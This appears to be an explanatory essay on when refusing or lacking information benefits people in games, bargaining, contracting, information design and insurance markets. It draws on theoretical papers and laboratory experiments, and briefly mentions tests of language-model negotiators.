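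If neither player has seen the coin, the guesser does best to pick left one time in three, which earns her 33 cents on average wherever he hides. If only she has seen it, and he knows this, she can pick right on heads and left on tails and earn 50 cents on average wherever he hides, so his knowing that she looked does her no harm. If both have seen it, he always hides on the right on tails, and she gets nothing. On heads, both choose at random, and she gets 50 cents on average. Public information therefore leaves her with an average of 25 cents, less than if neither had seen the coin, because he can use it too.

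Her advantage may not last if they play many rounds after a single toss. Suppose each sees what the other picked, but they settle up only at the end. If she favours the right after heads, he will notice and work out how the coin landed. A theorem by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, which Lehrer and Rosenberg use in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (2003), gives her long-run average. For this game it is 33 cents a round, the same as if she had never seen the coin, so in the long run her information neither helps nor hurts her.

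This safety depends on the players agreeing about the odds. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) shows that even a small departure from zero-sum payoffs or from shared beliefs can give a player reason to refuse information. Without the sponsor, for example, Ruth's bet is zero-sum. Suppose she bets $1 that the box is full. If she thinks it is full with probability 3/4 and her rival thinks it is empty with probability 3/4, each expects to gain 50 cents. If he sees her look, he will turn down any bet she still wants to make, and both lose that expected gain.

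Outside zero-sum games, Bassan and colleagues give examples of almost every pattern. Information can help both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who doesn't, and it can also hurt both. Some of the examples are coordination games, where one might expect public information to be useful.

*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which everyone can benefit from more information. In these games, one combination of payoffs is best for all players at once when they have the fuller information. An example is two friends who want only to meet at whichever café is open. The best combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less detailed information gives any player more. Worse equilibria may still exist, because each friend could expect the other to go to the wrong café.

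Osborne's game fails the condition. When the column player is informed, the row player can get at most 2 and the column player at most 3, but no outcome gives both players their maximum. Scarsini and colleagues also show that one cannot relax the condition by looking only at the payoffs the players could reach. Whenever no combination of those payoffs is best for everyone, there is a game with the same possible payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

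Whitmeyer finds another set of safe cases in games where an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver then acts on it. For instance, an employer might see an applicant's test result before the applicant decides how much education to get. The employer learns something from the result, but the result may also change what the applicant's education reveals. Whitmeyer asks whether such public information can hurt the receiver, assuming that the two always play the receiver's best equilibrium and that the receiver cares about the message only for what it reveals.

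Ignorance can't benefit the receiver if there are only two possible states, or if the receiver has only two actions and there are either at most three states, at most two messages, or only messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Outside these cases, Whitmeyer constructs games in which learning something in advance makes the sender reveal so much less that the receiver would rather not have learned it.

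### How common is negative value?

*Value of information in noncooperative games* shows that in nearly every game, some small change to an information source gives a player more information but a lower expected utility. Harm from information therefore seems almost universal, since the result covers zero-sum games and even decisions made alone. The paper treats the source's error rates as quantities that one can adjust slightly. Each adjustment changes both the amount of information, measured for instance in bits, and the player's expected utility. Unless the two always change in exact proportion, which is rare, some adjustment will increase the information and lower the utility.

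This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a source can become more accurate about one thing and less accurate about another. Suppose an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and that investing gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad, as in one of the paper's examples. One test passes half of the good investments and none of the bad ones, while another passes all the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones. By the standard measure from information theory, the first test supplies about 0.31 bits and the second about 0.40. Yet an investor who buys whatever passes expects to gain 0.25 with the first test and only 0.10 with the second, because the second lets through some bad investments, each of which loses twice what a good one gains.

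Both tests are still better than no test, since without one the investor would stay out and get nothing. The statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to a source can never help a lone decision-maker. His theorem doesn't rank these two tests, because neither is a noisier copy of the other. For someone deciding alone, this comparison is a reason not to price information by the number of bits, but it gives no reason to prefer ignorance.

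The paper finds that in games with several players, a small change to an information source can often make it less informative and leave every player better off. This is likely whenever the source has more adjustable error rates than the game has players, but it cannot happen if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

In one of the paper's examples, a leader chooses left or right, and then a follower chooses left or right. If both choose left, the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 2. If both choose right, each gets 4. If the leader chooses left and the follower right, they get 3 and 1, respectively. If the leader chooses right and the follower left, they get 6 and 3. A follower who sees the leader's choice does best to copy it, so the leader chooses left and the follower gets 2. If the follower can't see the choice, the leader does better by choosing right whatever the follower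 does, so both choose right and the follower gets 4.

The economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even the slightest error in what the follower sees can undo the leader's advantage. If the follower were sure that the leader had gone left, she would dismiss any sign of a move right as an error and go left herself. The leader could then go right and collect 6. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore the one in which both go right, as they would if the follower saw nothing. There are also equilibria with randomising. When errors are rare, one of these is close to the outcome with perfect sight, so a little noise doesn't guarantee the follower her 4.

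## How can not looking win trust, effort and investment from others?

In the $10 game, the responder's ignorance wins her a larger share of a fixed sum. Ignorance can also persuade someone to do something that benefits both sides. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) starts with an everyday example. People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and suspicious of one who first asks how long it is. Both may say yes, but the one who asked might have refused a longer paper.

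### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues model this as a repeated game. In each round, the first player receives an envelope containing the amount she could earn by letting her partner down. She decides whether to open it, and then whether to cooperate or defect. Her partner sees both choices and may end the relationship. If he doesn't, another round follows with probability *w*.

When she cooperates, she earns *a* and he earns *b*. When she defects, he gets *d*, which is negative, and she gets either a small temptation *l*, with probability *p*, or a large one, *h*. Both *l* and *h* are greater than *a*. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is negative, so he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is small.

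Suppose he leaves if she looks or defects. If she always cooperates without looking, the relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so she expects a/(1 − w). If she opens the envelope, he will leave at the end of the round whatever she does, so she may as well defect, which earns her pl + (1 − p)h on average. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium when:

a/(1 − w) ≥ p · l + (1 − p) · h

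If he let her look and left only after a defection, she would have to resist even a large temptation after seeing it. That requires a/(1 − w) ≥ h, which is harder to satisfy because someone who hasn't looked has to resist only the average temptation.

For example, suppose that cooperating earns each of them $1 a round. If she defects, he loses $5 and she gains $2 four times in five and $10 otherwise. The chance of another round is also four in five, so the relationship lasts five rounds on average if she always cooperates. Without looking, she expects $5 from cooperating and $3.60 from defecting, so she cooperates. If she had seen a $10 temptation, she would have taken it. If he tolerated her looking, she would cooperate until the first large temptation and earn about $7.78 on average, while he would lose about 56 cents.

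Even then, trust isn't guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which she defects and he leaves at once. And if she never looks, he gains nothing by watching whether she does, so he might stop. Hoffman and colleagues answer that he does better to keep watching if there is even a small chance that she will look.

In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) raise a different objection. The equilibrium assumes that a player who has looked once will defect from then on, but a real person would probably still cooperate when the temptation was small. They therefore study a single-round game. She decides whether to look, and then he either walks away, which leaves both with nothing, or stays and lets her choose whether to cooperate.

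In the simulations, cooperation gives each player 4. If she defects, either she gets 1 and he loses 2, or she gets 5 and he loses 10, so she is tempted only in the second case. The outcome depends on how often defecting would give her only 1.

| Chance of the low payoff | If she hasn't looked | If she has looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | She would defect, so he leaves | He expects −8.6 from staying, so he leaves | Both get 0 |
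| 40% | She cooperates, so he stays | He expects −4.4 from staying, so he leaves | She doesn't look, and both get 4 |
| 80% | She cooperates, so he stays | He expects 1.2 from staying, so he stays | She looks and gets 4.2 on average, and he gets 1.2 |

In the middle case, looking lowers her payoff by 4. If he had to stay, looking would raise it by 0.6. In the last case, he would like to get her to cooperate without looking by threatening to leave if she looks, but she knows he would stay. With these payoffs, she cooperates without looking when the chance of the low payoff is between 25 and about 71 per cent. The range is wider if defection hurts him most when it tempts her most.

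Players can reach this outcome without working out the equilibrium. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 players who tended to copy higher earners in their own population and occasionally tried a random strategy. All the first players began by defecting without looking, and all the partners began by walking away. When the chance of the low payoff was 40 per cent, the first players soon learned to cooperate without looking and the partners learned to stay. At 10 per cent the partners mostly kept walking away, and at 80 per cent they stayed even when the first players looked. When players copied one another almost regardless of earnings, only about a quarter of games ended in cooperation.

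Hoffman and colleagues found something similar in the repeated game. When the first players settled on not looking, only some of their partners left if the first player looked, while the rest left only after a defection. This mix is stable if enough partners leave in response to looking. In the dollar example, at least 56 per cent of them must do so, or the first player would do better to look and defect when the temptation is large.

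There is less evidence that this explains human behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated. They also suggest that a taboo against even considering some trades, such as selling a child, should arise where temptations are rare but large and giving in does great harm, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that taboos follow this pattern.

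Hilbe and colleagues contrast their account with the economist Robert Frank's theory that emotions commit people to acts that would never benefit them. In the envelope game, a player commits only to ignoring how large the temptation is this time, and cooperation must still benefit her on average. But she must be unable to look secretly.

### Paying before the price is set

Trust also matters when someone has to spend money before agreeing on a price. Suppose a supplier retools his factory for one customer. Once he has paid to retool, the customer can offer a price that covers only his remaining costs. If he expects this, he won't retool. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kraehmer explains that it is most severe when the value of the investment becomes public, because whoever sets the price can then take the whole gain.

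*Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) describes a 1987 model by Michael Riordan in which a government may refuse to learn a defence firm's costs for this reason. Suppose a part is worth $100 to a customer but costs her supplier $120 to make. He can spend $10 on retooling, which cuts the cost to $20 with probability 0.4 and to $60 otherwise. She then names a price, which he can accept or refuse.

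If she can see his costs, she offers exactly his cost, $20 or $60. Either way he would lose the $10 he spent on retooling, so he doesn't retool and they don't trade. If she can't see them, she offers $60, because that always succeeds and gains her $40, while an offer of $20 succeeds only 40 per cent of the time and gains her $32 on average. He makes $40 when his cost is low, or $16 on average, which leaves him $6 after paying for the retooling, so both do better than if she could see his costs.

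Her ignorance makes her overpay by $40 whenever his cost turns out to be low. If the low cost had a probability of 0.6, she would risk offering $20, so he would again refuse to retool and her ignorance would achieve nothing.

She could avoid overpaying if she could promise a price in advance and keep to it. He would retool for a guaranteed $54, for example, if he also had to deliver when his cost was high. But such promises work only if the parties can't revise them. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which language models played a seller who could adapt a product and a buyer who might purchase it. The seller always adapted the product when the buyer could purchase at $15,000 or not at all, but never when the buyer could also decline that price and offer another. The seller also never adapted it when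 there was no contract.

Hiding the supplier's investment isn't always enough either. Suppose retooling costs $20 and always cuts his cost from $60 to $20. If the buyer can see whether he has retooled, he won't do it, so she pays $60 and gains $40. If she can't see, neither can settle on a predictable choice, because she would offer $20 if she were sure he had retooled, leaving him to regret it, and $60 if she were sure he hadn't, leaving him to wish he had. In equilibrium, he retools and she offers $20 half the time each, independently. A quarter of their deals fall through, and on average she still gains $40 and he still gains nothing.

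A partial check works better. Suppose an inspection detects half of all retooled factories and never wrongly reports that a factory has been retooled. In one equilibrium, he retools two times in three, and she offers $20 if the inspection detects the retooling and $60 otherwise. No deal falls through, her average gain rises to about $53, and he still breaks even. *Information control in the hold‐up problem* analyses the reverse case, in which the buyer invests and the seller sets the price. There, choosing what the seller learns can always improve on letting her see the investment, but it can't achieve full efficiency.

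More investment also doesn't necessarily help the person who makes it. In *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation* (Nguyen and Tan, 2026), a seller has some information about a buyer's cost of investing. Among the outcomes where neither can gain without the other losing, those with more investment raise the seller's payoff by more than the value the extra investment creates, so the buyer ends up with less. *Information and the Hold-Up Problem* finds conditions under which a seller's ability to see the buyer's investment hurts the seller, helps the buyer and reduces investment, and other conditions under which it raises investment and welfare.

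### Employers who know too much

Better information can also weaken an employer's threats. In *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995), a principal who can cheaply learn about an agent finds it harder to commit to punishing poor results. Dewatripont and Maskin explain that the agent in this model makes an effort twice and the principal can learn about the agent's ability after the first time.

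Suppose an employer hires a worker who has a 50 per cent chance of being able, and neither of them knows whether he is. In the first year, an able worker who makes an effort has an 80 per cent chance of a success worth $10,000 to the employer. A worker who is unable or makes no effort always fails. In the second year only ability matters. An able worker earns the employer $10,000, an unable one earns her nothing, and a replacement earns her $6,000 on average. Effort costs the worker $2,000, and keeping the job for the second year is worth $6,000 to him.

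If she will learn his ability after the first year, she will keep him only if he is able. His effort can't affect her decision, so he makes none. She expects nothing from the first year and $8,000 from the second. If she will see only his results, she will keep him after a success and replace him after a failure, since most workers who fail are unable. Effort then gives him a 40 per cent chance of keeping the job, which is worth $2,400 to him, so he makes the effort. She expects $4,000 from the first year and $7,600 from the second.

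The employer loses $400 in the second year because she sometimes dismisses an able worker who was unlucky, but she gains ten times as much from the worker's effort in the first year. A written rule that anyone who fails must be dismissed could have the same effect, but if she then learned that a worker who failed was able, both of them would want to cancel the rule. Crémer argues that better information makes a promise not to renegotiate less credible.

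Dewatripont and Maskin mention their own similar work on lending. If a creditor sees little of what an entrepreneur does, his threat not to refinance a bad project may be more believable, which discourages people with poor projects from applying.

In their main model, a manager wants the firm's owner to insure him against the risk that a task will be hard to delegate. He first buys equipment and then hires staff. If the owner sees the equipment, she may be able to tell how hard the task is to delegate, and the two will then renegotiate the staffing terms. Renegotiation makes the staffing efficient, but it can undermine the insurance those terms were meant to provide, so she may do better to observe only the hiring. If the two could rule out renegotiation, observing more would never hurt, because the contract would not have to depend on the extra information.

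An employer or owner who could start monitoring at any time would be tempted to. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a refusal to monitor is credible when monitoring has to begin early. If a firm sends nobody to watch while a manager invests in something intangible, it may not be able to find out later how much he invested.

### Seeing less and learning more

An observer can also gain by choosing to see someone else's actions less clearly. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer 2019) illustrates this with a well-known game about breakfast. A man is strong with probability 2/3 and otherwise weak, and only he knows which. He orders beer or quiche, and a stranger who sees his order decides whether to fight him. She gets 1 if she fights a weak man or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. A strong man prefers beer and a weak man prefers quiche. Either man gets 1 from having his preferred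 breakfast and 2 from avoiding a fight.

If she sees the order, she learns nothing from it. If only weak men ordered quiche, she would fight anyone who did, so weak men would order beer instead. She therefore never fights, which is the right choice two times in three.

Now suppose she sees only a report from a waiter. He says "don't fight" about everyone who orders beer and half of those who order quiche, and "fight" about the rest. A weak man who orders quiche gets his favourite meal but faces a fight half the time, which lowers his payoff by 1 on average. Ordering beer would lower it by the same amount, so he is willing to order quiche. Strong men order beer. She can follow the waiter's advice and be right five times in six. If he said "fight" about more than half of the quiche orders, weak men would switch to beer and she would learn nothing.

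She could get the same result by promising to fight half of the men she saw ordering quiche, but she would then want to fight all of them. She never wants to depart from the waiter's advice. Whitmeyer proves that when the observer has only two possible actions and cares about the message only for what it reveals, a suitably blurred view of the message is as good for her as being able to commit to a response.

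An observer who has two actions and can choose how to blur her view is also never worse off for learning something beforehand, unlike the receivers in some of Whitmeyer's other games. Universities blur their view in a similar way when an admissions form asks for the range an applicant's test score falls in instead of the exact score.

### Messages that people refuse to read

The waiter's report works because the stranger is willing to listen to it. Economists who study information design usually assume that everyone will listen. In their models, a designer tries to influence what people do by choosing what message to send each of them in each situation. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, add a stage at which each person can publicly and irrevocably refuse to look at their message.

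In one of their examples, a government agency needs one of two internet systems but lacks the expertise to know which. It can publish a report on its operations that would let bidders work out which one it needs. A small company can either invest in one of the systems before bidding, which lets it bid low, or bid high without investing. A large company chooses only whether to bid high or low. The table lists the small company's payoff first.

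| Small company | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the right system | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Doesn't invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in the wrong system | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both read the report, the small company invests in the right system whatever it expects the large one to bid. The large company therefore bids low, and each gets 1. The agency wants this outcome. But the small company can submit its bid before the report comes out. If it invested then, it would choose the right system only half the time and would earn an average of 1.5 against a high bid and −0.5 against a low one, so it does better not to invest. The large company sees this and bids high, and each gets 2. The agency ends up with two high bids and no tailored system.

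A designer therefore has to make people want to look, which can mean telling them more than the designer would like. Taneva and Wiseman show this with an example in which the designer could be a central bank that wants to stop traders from attacking a currency. The currency is equally likely to be weak or strong. One trader can bring down a weak currency, but a strong one falls only if at least two attack. A trader who attacks a strong currency alone loses 1. If everyone attacks, each gains 1.

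If the traders had to listen, the bank could tell them all to hold back whenever the currency was strong and half the time when it was weak. A trader told to hold back would think the currency strong with probability 2/3 and would be just willing to obey, so the bank would prevent an attack three times in four. But a trader who publicly refuses to listen will attack. The others then know they won't be alone, so they attack too, and each gains 1 instead of an average of 0.25.

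The bank does best by revealing the truth every time. Traders who listen can then safely leave a strong currency alone even if one trader refuses to, and that trader no longer gains by attacking without knowing whether the currency is strong. The bank succeeds only half the time, but any vaguer message would fail completely. If the payoff from a joint attack on a weak currency were even slightly above 1, no message would work.

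Taneva and Wiseman find other departures from the standard theory. The right to refuse information can leave every recipient worse off, even when the designer wants only to help them, because each may gain by refusing no matter what the others do. Sending everything at once can also be better than holding some back until someone refuses to look, since people may refuse the later message too.

Letting recipients talk to each other can now solve the problem, though it can never help the designer in the standard theory. In one example, two players each get 2 if both know the facts, but the first gets 3 if he publicly stays ignorant while the second is informed. The designer can offer the facts only to the first player and let him pass them on. If he refuses to look, both stay ignorant and he gets nothing. He gets 1 if he looks but doesn't share the facts, and 2 if he shares them, so he looks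 and tells the second player.

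## Do people choose ignorance when it pays?

To gain from ignorance, a person has to expect that someone else will react in her favor if she refuses information that looks useful, and then refuse it. Economists have tested whether people manage this, mostly in experiments with students playing for small sums.

### Fifteen rounds of the demand game

Poulsen and Roos ran the demand game in 2006 with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Each pair had 100 points to divide, worth about $3.60. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds but played each round with a randomly chosen partner. After each round, each player learned what the other had claimed and whether the responder had chosen to look.

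The experiment had four versions. In the main one, with 72 participants, the first mover knew before making his claim whether the responder would see it. In the second, with 44, she also chose whether to look, but he didn't learn her choice until the round was over. In the third, with 64, she decided only after he had made his claim. In the fourth, with 74, she always saw the claim. In theory, responders should refuse to look in the main version but should look in the second and third.

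In the first round of the main version, fewer than 40 per cent of responders refused. The rate then climbed steadily to more than 85 per cent and averaged 71 per cent overall. Most responders looked from the start when the first mover couldn't tell whether they would. On average, 18 per cent refused if they decided before he made his claim, and 11 per cent if they decided afterwards.

The table gives average results in points for the two versions in which responders decided first.

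| | She looked, and he knew | She refused, and he knew | She looked, and he couldn't tell | She refused, and he couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's claim | 63.3 | 49.6 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Responder's claim | 42.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| First mover's earnings | 45.9 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 23.8 |
| Responder's earnings | 31.2 | 46.3 | 33.7 | 21.4 |

First movers reacted to an open refusal much as Schelling's argument requires. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that they claimed exactly 50 points after 343 of the 382 refusals, and more than 50 after only five. Poulsen concludes that they didn't hold the refusal against the responder. When the refusal was secret, first movers went on claiming about 60, the blind responders asked for about 49, and more than half of the points went to nobody.

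Looking lowered a responder's earnings by about 15 points, rather than the 49 that the theory predicts. Responders who looked should have earned one point at most, but they earned 31, because many of them would rather get nothing than accept a small share, and first movers took this into account. In the version where responders always saw the claim, 22 per cent of them asked for too much when the first mover claimed 65, and 70 per cent did when he claimed 80.

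In theory, she gains those points at the first mover's expense. In the Copenhagen experiment, he earned 46 points whether she looked or not, and almost all of her gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Pairs reached a deal 93 per cent of the time when she openly refused to look and 76 per cent of the time when she openly chose to look.

Poulsen attributes the slow start to an "information is good" bias that people bring from everyday life, where it usually serves them well. The responders may have overcome it without fully understanding the game, because Poulsen and Roos found that they were more likely to refuse if refusing had paid them well in earlier rounds. In some of their estimates, refusals also rise over time for reasons that past earnings don't explain, which Poulsen and Roos interpret as growing understanding. The responders had 15 attempts with immediate feedback,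 whereas someone negotiating the price of a house is closer to the first round, when most people got it wrong.

The equal split also made refusing easy to forgive, since a responder who refused was asking only for half. A bet or a mandate could in theory win a negotiator nearly everything, but people seem reluctant to demand that much. Poulsen describes an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and both sides get nothing if the responder rejects it. When responders could hire a delegate and publicly set the delegate's pay, none chose to pay only for a deal that gave them almost all the money. Their share rose from 39 to 49 per cent, so the mandate gained them about as much as the Danish responders gained by not looking.

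### When ignorance looks like an excuse

In the demand game, the responder avoids learning what the other player has done, whereas Conrads and Irlenbusch studied proposers who avoid learning how their own offer will affect the other player. In their game, a proposer makes one of two offers, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, both get nothing. If he accepts, his payoff depends on which of two equally likely cases has come up, and he always knows which.

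| | Proposer gets | Responder gets in case 1 | Responder gets in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | €6 | €1 | €5 |
| Offer B | €4 | €5 | €1 |

If both players cared only about money, he would accept even €1, so she would always offer A, whether or not she knew the case. Ignorance can help her only if he would reject €1 from someone who knew the case but accept it from someone who didn't. The experiment therefore tests a different mechanism from the commitment in the demand game, although both go back to Schelling.

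The 592 participants, recruited from a subject pool in Cologne, each played once. Each responder said in advance which offers he would accept, so the counts below include responses to offers that nobody made. The counts show how many responders in case 1 would have accepted €1.

| Version | What the responder knew about the proposer | Would accept €1 |
|---|---|---|
| Case always shown to her | She knew the case | 11 of 16 (69%) |
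| Case always hidden from her | She didn't know the case | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Open choice | She chose to look | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Open choice | She chose not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Looking may fail | She chose to look and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Looking may fail | She didn't know the case, perhaps by choice | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Hidden choice | Nothing | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Proposers did well when ignorance was imposed on them. Of the 32 who could not see the case, 30 offered A, and nearly every responder was ready to accept it. These proposers earned €5.69 on average, compared with €5.19 for those who always saw the case.

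When proposers had an open choice, 23 of 95 declined to look, and all 23 offered A. Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected responders to treat this as no better than knowing greed, since looking was free. Responders were somewhat more lenient towards it, with 58 per cent accepting rather than 40, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance when one group has only 12 people. The responders' answers about their own behaviour are stronger evidence. Among the 35 in case 1 whose proposer had looked, 14 would accept €1 from her, while 21 said they would have accepted it if she hadn't looked.

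In the next version, an attempt to look failed half the time, and the responder couldn't tell a failed attempt from a refusal. Again about a quarter of the proposers chose not to look, but another 38 tried and failed, so most of the 63 ignorant proposers had wanted to know. Sixty-eight per cent of responders would accept €1 from an ignorant proposer, ten points more than when responders knew the ignorance was deliberate. They seem to have given ignorant proposers the benefit of the doubt, but the groups are too small to be confident of the difference.

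A proposer who sees that it is case 1 can offer B and be sure of €4. Offering A without looking earns more on average in that case only if more than two-thirds of responders accept it. At 94 per cent acceptance, A is worth about €5.60. At 68 per cent it is worth barely more than €4, and at 58 per cent it is worth less. In the version where looking could fail, ignorant proposers earned significantly more than informed ones, €5.20 against €4.83, but the acceptance rates suggest that a proposer deciding whether to look had almost nothing to gain either way. With an open choice, Conrads and Irlenbusch found no significant difference in earnings.

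Intentions also affected how responders judged proposers who knew the case. When the proposer had been shown the case automatically, 69 per cent of responders would accept €1 from her. Only 40 per cent would accept the same offer when she had chosen to find out how it would affect the responder. Looking and then taking the larger share was therefore riskier for proposers when looking was optional.

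Responders had some reason to be suspicious of proposers who didn't look. Of the 23 who didn't, 12 said they would still have offered A if they had seen that it was case 1. Only 3 of the 35 proposers who saw case 1 offered it. One of the 23 explained that not looking gave her an excuse, and that the responder then wouldn't think she was being mean on purpose. Nineteen of the 23 expected a responder to accept €1 from someone who hadn't looked, compared with only 26 of the 72 who looked. This disagreement about how responders would react is part of the reason one group looked and the other didn't.

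When the responder couldn't find out whether the proposer had looked, only 4 of 32 proposers chose not to look. If people avoided the information only to spare their own consciences, a motive that other experiments have isolated, they should have avoided it just as often in private. The drop suggests that some proposers avoided it because the responder could find out, but four people are too few to settle this.

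### Choosing together

In both experiments, only one player could refuse the information. In a more recent one, *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025), each member of a pair decided whether to learn which of two games they were about to play. The information was free, and each player found out the other's decision before the game began. In one environment both games were of common interest, in a second both were of conflicting interest, and a third had one of each.

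A made-up example shows why refusing might help in the third. Two players each choose to share or grab. They get 4 each if both share and 1 each if both grab. If only one grabs, the sharer loses 4, while the grabber gets 1 in the first game and 6 in the second. The two games are equally likely. If neither player knows which one they are in, grabbing from someone who shares is worth 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from sharing, so two players who expect each other to share will do so. But if one of them openly finds out which game it is, she will grab whenever it is the second. Her partner can expect at most zero from sharing and 1 from grabbing, so he grabs, she does too, and each gets 1.

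Kandel and colleagues conclude that participants saw that forgoing information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that participants' tendency to forgo it matched what rational players would do. This conclusion is more favourable than the first rounds in Copenhagen would suggest.

*Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from 384 students in Jena. Pairs played between 7 and 17 rounds of a game in which each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People often cooperate in such games until the end is near and then stop. Before the first round, each player could find out how many rounds there would be. Someone who doesn't know which round is the last can't plan to defect in it, so two players might both gain by not finding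 out.

About 22 per cent refused the information. Roughly 16 per cent refused when their partner would learn of the choice, compared with 28 per cent when he wouldn't. If people were refusing in order to win their partner's trust, one would expect the reverse.

Ignorance did preserve cooperation in the last round. When both players knew the length of the game, cooperation fell from 38 per cent in the second-last round to 14 per cent in the last. When neither knew, it fell only from 33 to 30 per cent. Pairs in which neither knew also cooperated more in the first round, but their cooperation then fell faster, perhaps because any round after the seventh might be the last and each player feared cooperating when the other didn't. They earned no more overall. When only one player knew the length, that player tended to take advantage of the other in the last round.

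Bruttel and colleagues had little chance of detecting a benefit from mutual refusal, because both players refused in only about 5 per cent of pairings. Standard theory doesn't predict a benefit either. Everyone knew the game would last at most 17 rounds, so selfish players who reason backwards from round 17 should defect throughout, whatever else they know about its length.

### What the laboratory leaves open

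A high rate of refusal doesn't show that people have understood the strategy. According to an online summary of another ultimatum-game study, *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers*, 53 per cent of responders declined to find out whether an offer was fair. A responder offered 10 cents, for instance, could click a button to see whether the proposer had received 20 cents or a full dollar. Those who clicked rejected 39 per cent of the unfair offers, compared with 6 per cent among those who didn't. The researchers think people refused to avoid getting angry and to protect their self-esteem. Their ignorance made them easier to exploit, whereas the Danish responders used theirs to get a better deal.

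Conrads and Irlenbusch review older bargaining experiments, which also gave mixed results. In one from 1960, sellers who knew only their own payoffs tended to do better than buyers who knew both sides' payoffs, apparently because the sellers aimed higher and conceded less, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another, from 1982, negotiators made lower offers to people who didn't know how much money there was to divide. These people couldn't tell how unfair an offer was, so the negotiators had less to fear from making an unfair one.

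Merely being able to look can also hurt, as it does in Osborne's game when nobody can see whether the player looks. In a 2007 experiment by Poulsen and Tan, responders in an ultimatum game set the smallest offer they would accept. They set higher minimums when proposers could check this number for free before making an offer, though the increase was much smaller than theory predicts. About a third of the proposers who could check offered half without checking.

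It is hard to know what would happen with more money at stake. If people became less willing to reject a small share of a large sum, the results of the two main experiments should change in opposite directions. First movers in the demand game could safely claim more from a responder who looked, so the responder would gain more by refusing to look. In the Cologne game, responders would accept the poor offer from anyone, so the proposer would not need an excuse. It is also unclear whether students who play anonymously for an hour would treat a colleague or a long-standing supplier the same way. Conrads and Irlenbusch call for tests with repeated offers and with people who meet face to face.

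When a participant in the main demand game refused to look, the software made her refusal irreversible and reported it truthfully to the other player. Poulsen deliberately left out the question of how people create commitments, to keep the game simple. So the experiments show how people use a ready-made way of staying ignorant. A negotiator outside the laboratory would have to think of one herself, and then convince the other side that she hadn't looked at the information.

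So far, tests with artificial negotiators have studied information that the experimenter hands out. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models bargained as buyers and sellers, and some received information about the other side's preferences. Sellers did worse in every version with extra information, even when they were the ones who received it. The paper attributes the buyers' advantage to sellers who gave way on several terms at once and got nothing in return. The result doesn't make a case for ignorance, because Good's theorem assumes that an agent will make the best use of what it learns, and these sellers didn't.

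## How can public information destroy insurance?

People can insure one another only while they don't know who will need the money, so an early announcement can make insurance impossible. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. In bargaining, an informed person loses because an opponent or partner notices and reacts, but in a market, news can hurt people who aren't trying to outwit or bind anyone. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Jacques Drèze with first seeing that information could have a negative value for this reason, and Jack Hirshleifer with later formalising the argument.

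### A secret forecast and a public one

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community that lives on corn. Everyone has 100 units this year. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 if it is bad. A person's utility is the logarithm of what she eats this year plus the logarithm of what she eats next year. An extra unit therefore matters more to her when she has little, which makes her averse to risk. Her expected utility is:

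ln 100 + 0.6 · ln 200 + 0.4 · ln 80 ≈ 9.5370

Before the harvest, people can trade claims that pay one unit of corn if the harvest is good and claims that pay one unit if it is bad. Because everyone is alike, prices must settle where nobody wants to trade. A good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of this year's corn, and a bad-harvest claim costs 0.5. The bad-harvest claim costs more, even though a bad harvest is less likely, because corn would be scarcer after one.

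Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. Only she knows that her 80 bad-harvest claims are worthless, so she sells them for 40 units and buys 133 good-harvest claims. Next year she eats 333 units instead of 200. If she learns that the harvest will be bad, she sells her 200 good-harvest claims for 60 units, buys 120 bad-harvest claims, and eats 200 units instead of 80. The prospect of hearing the forecast raises her expected utility to 10.2100. She would gain as much if next year's harvest, good or bad, almost doubled for her alone.

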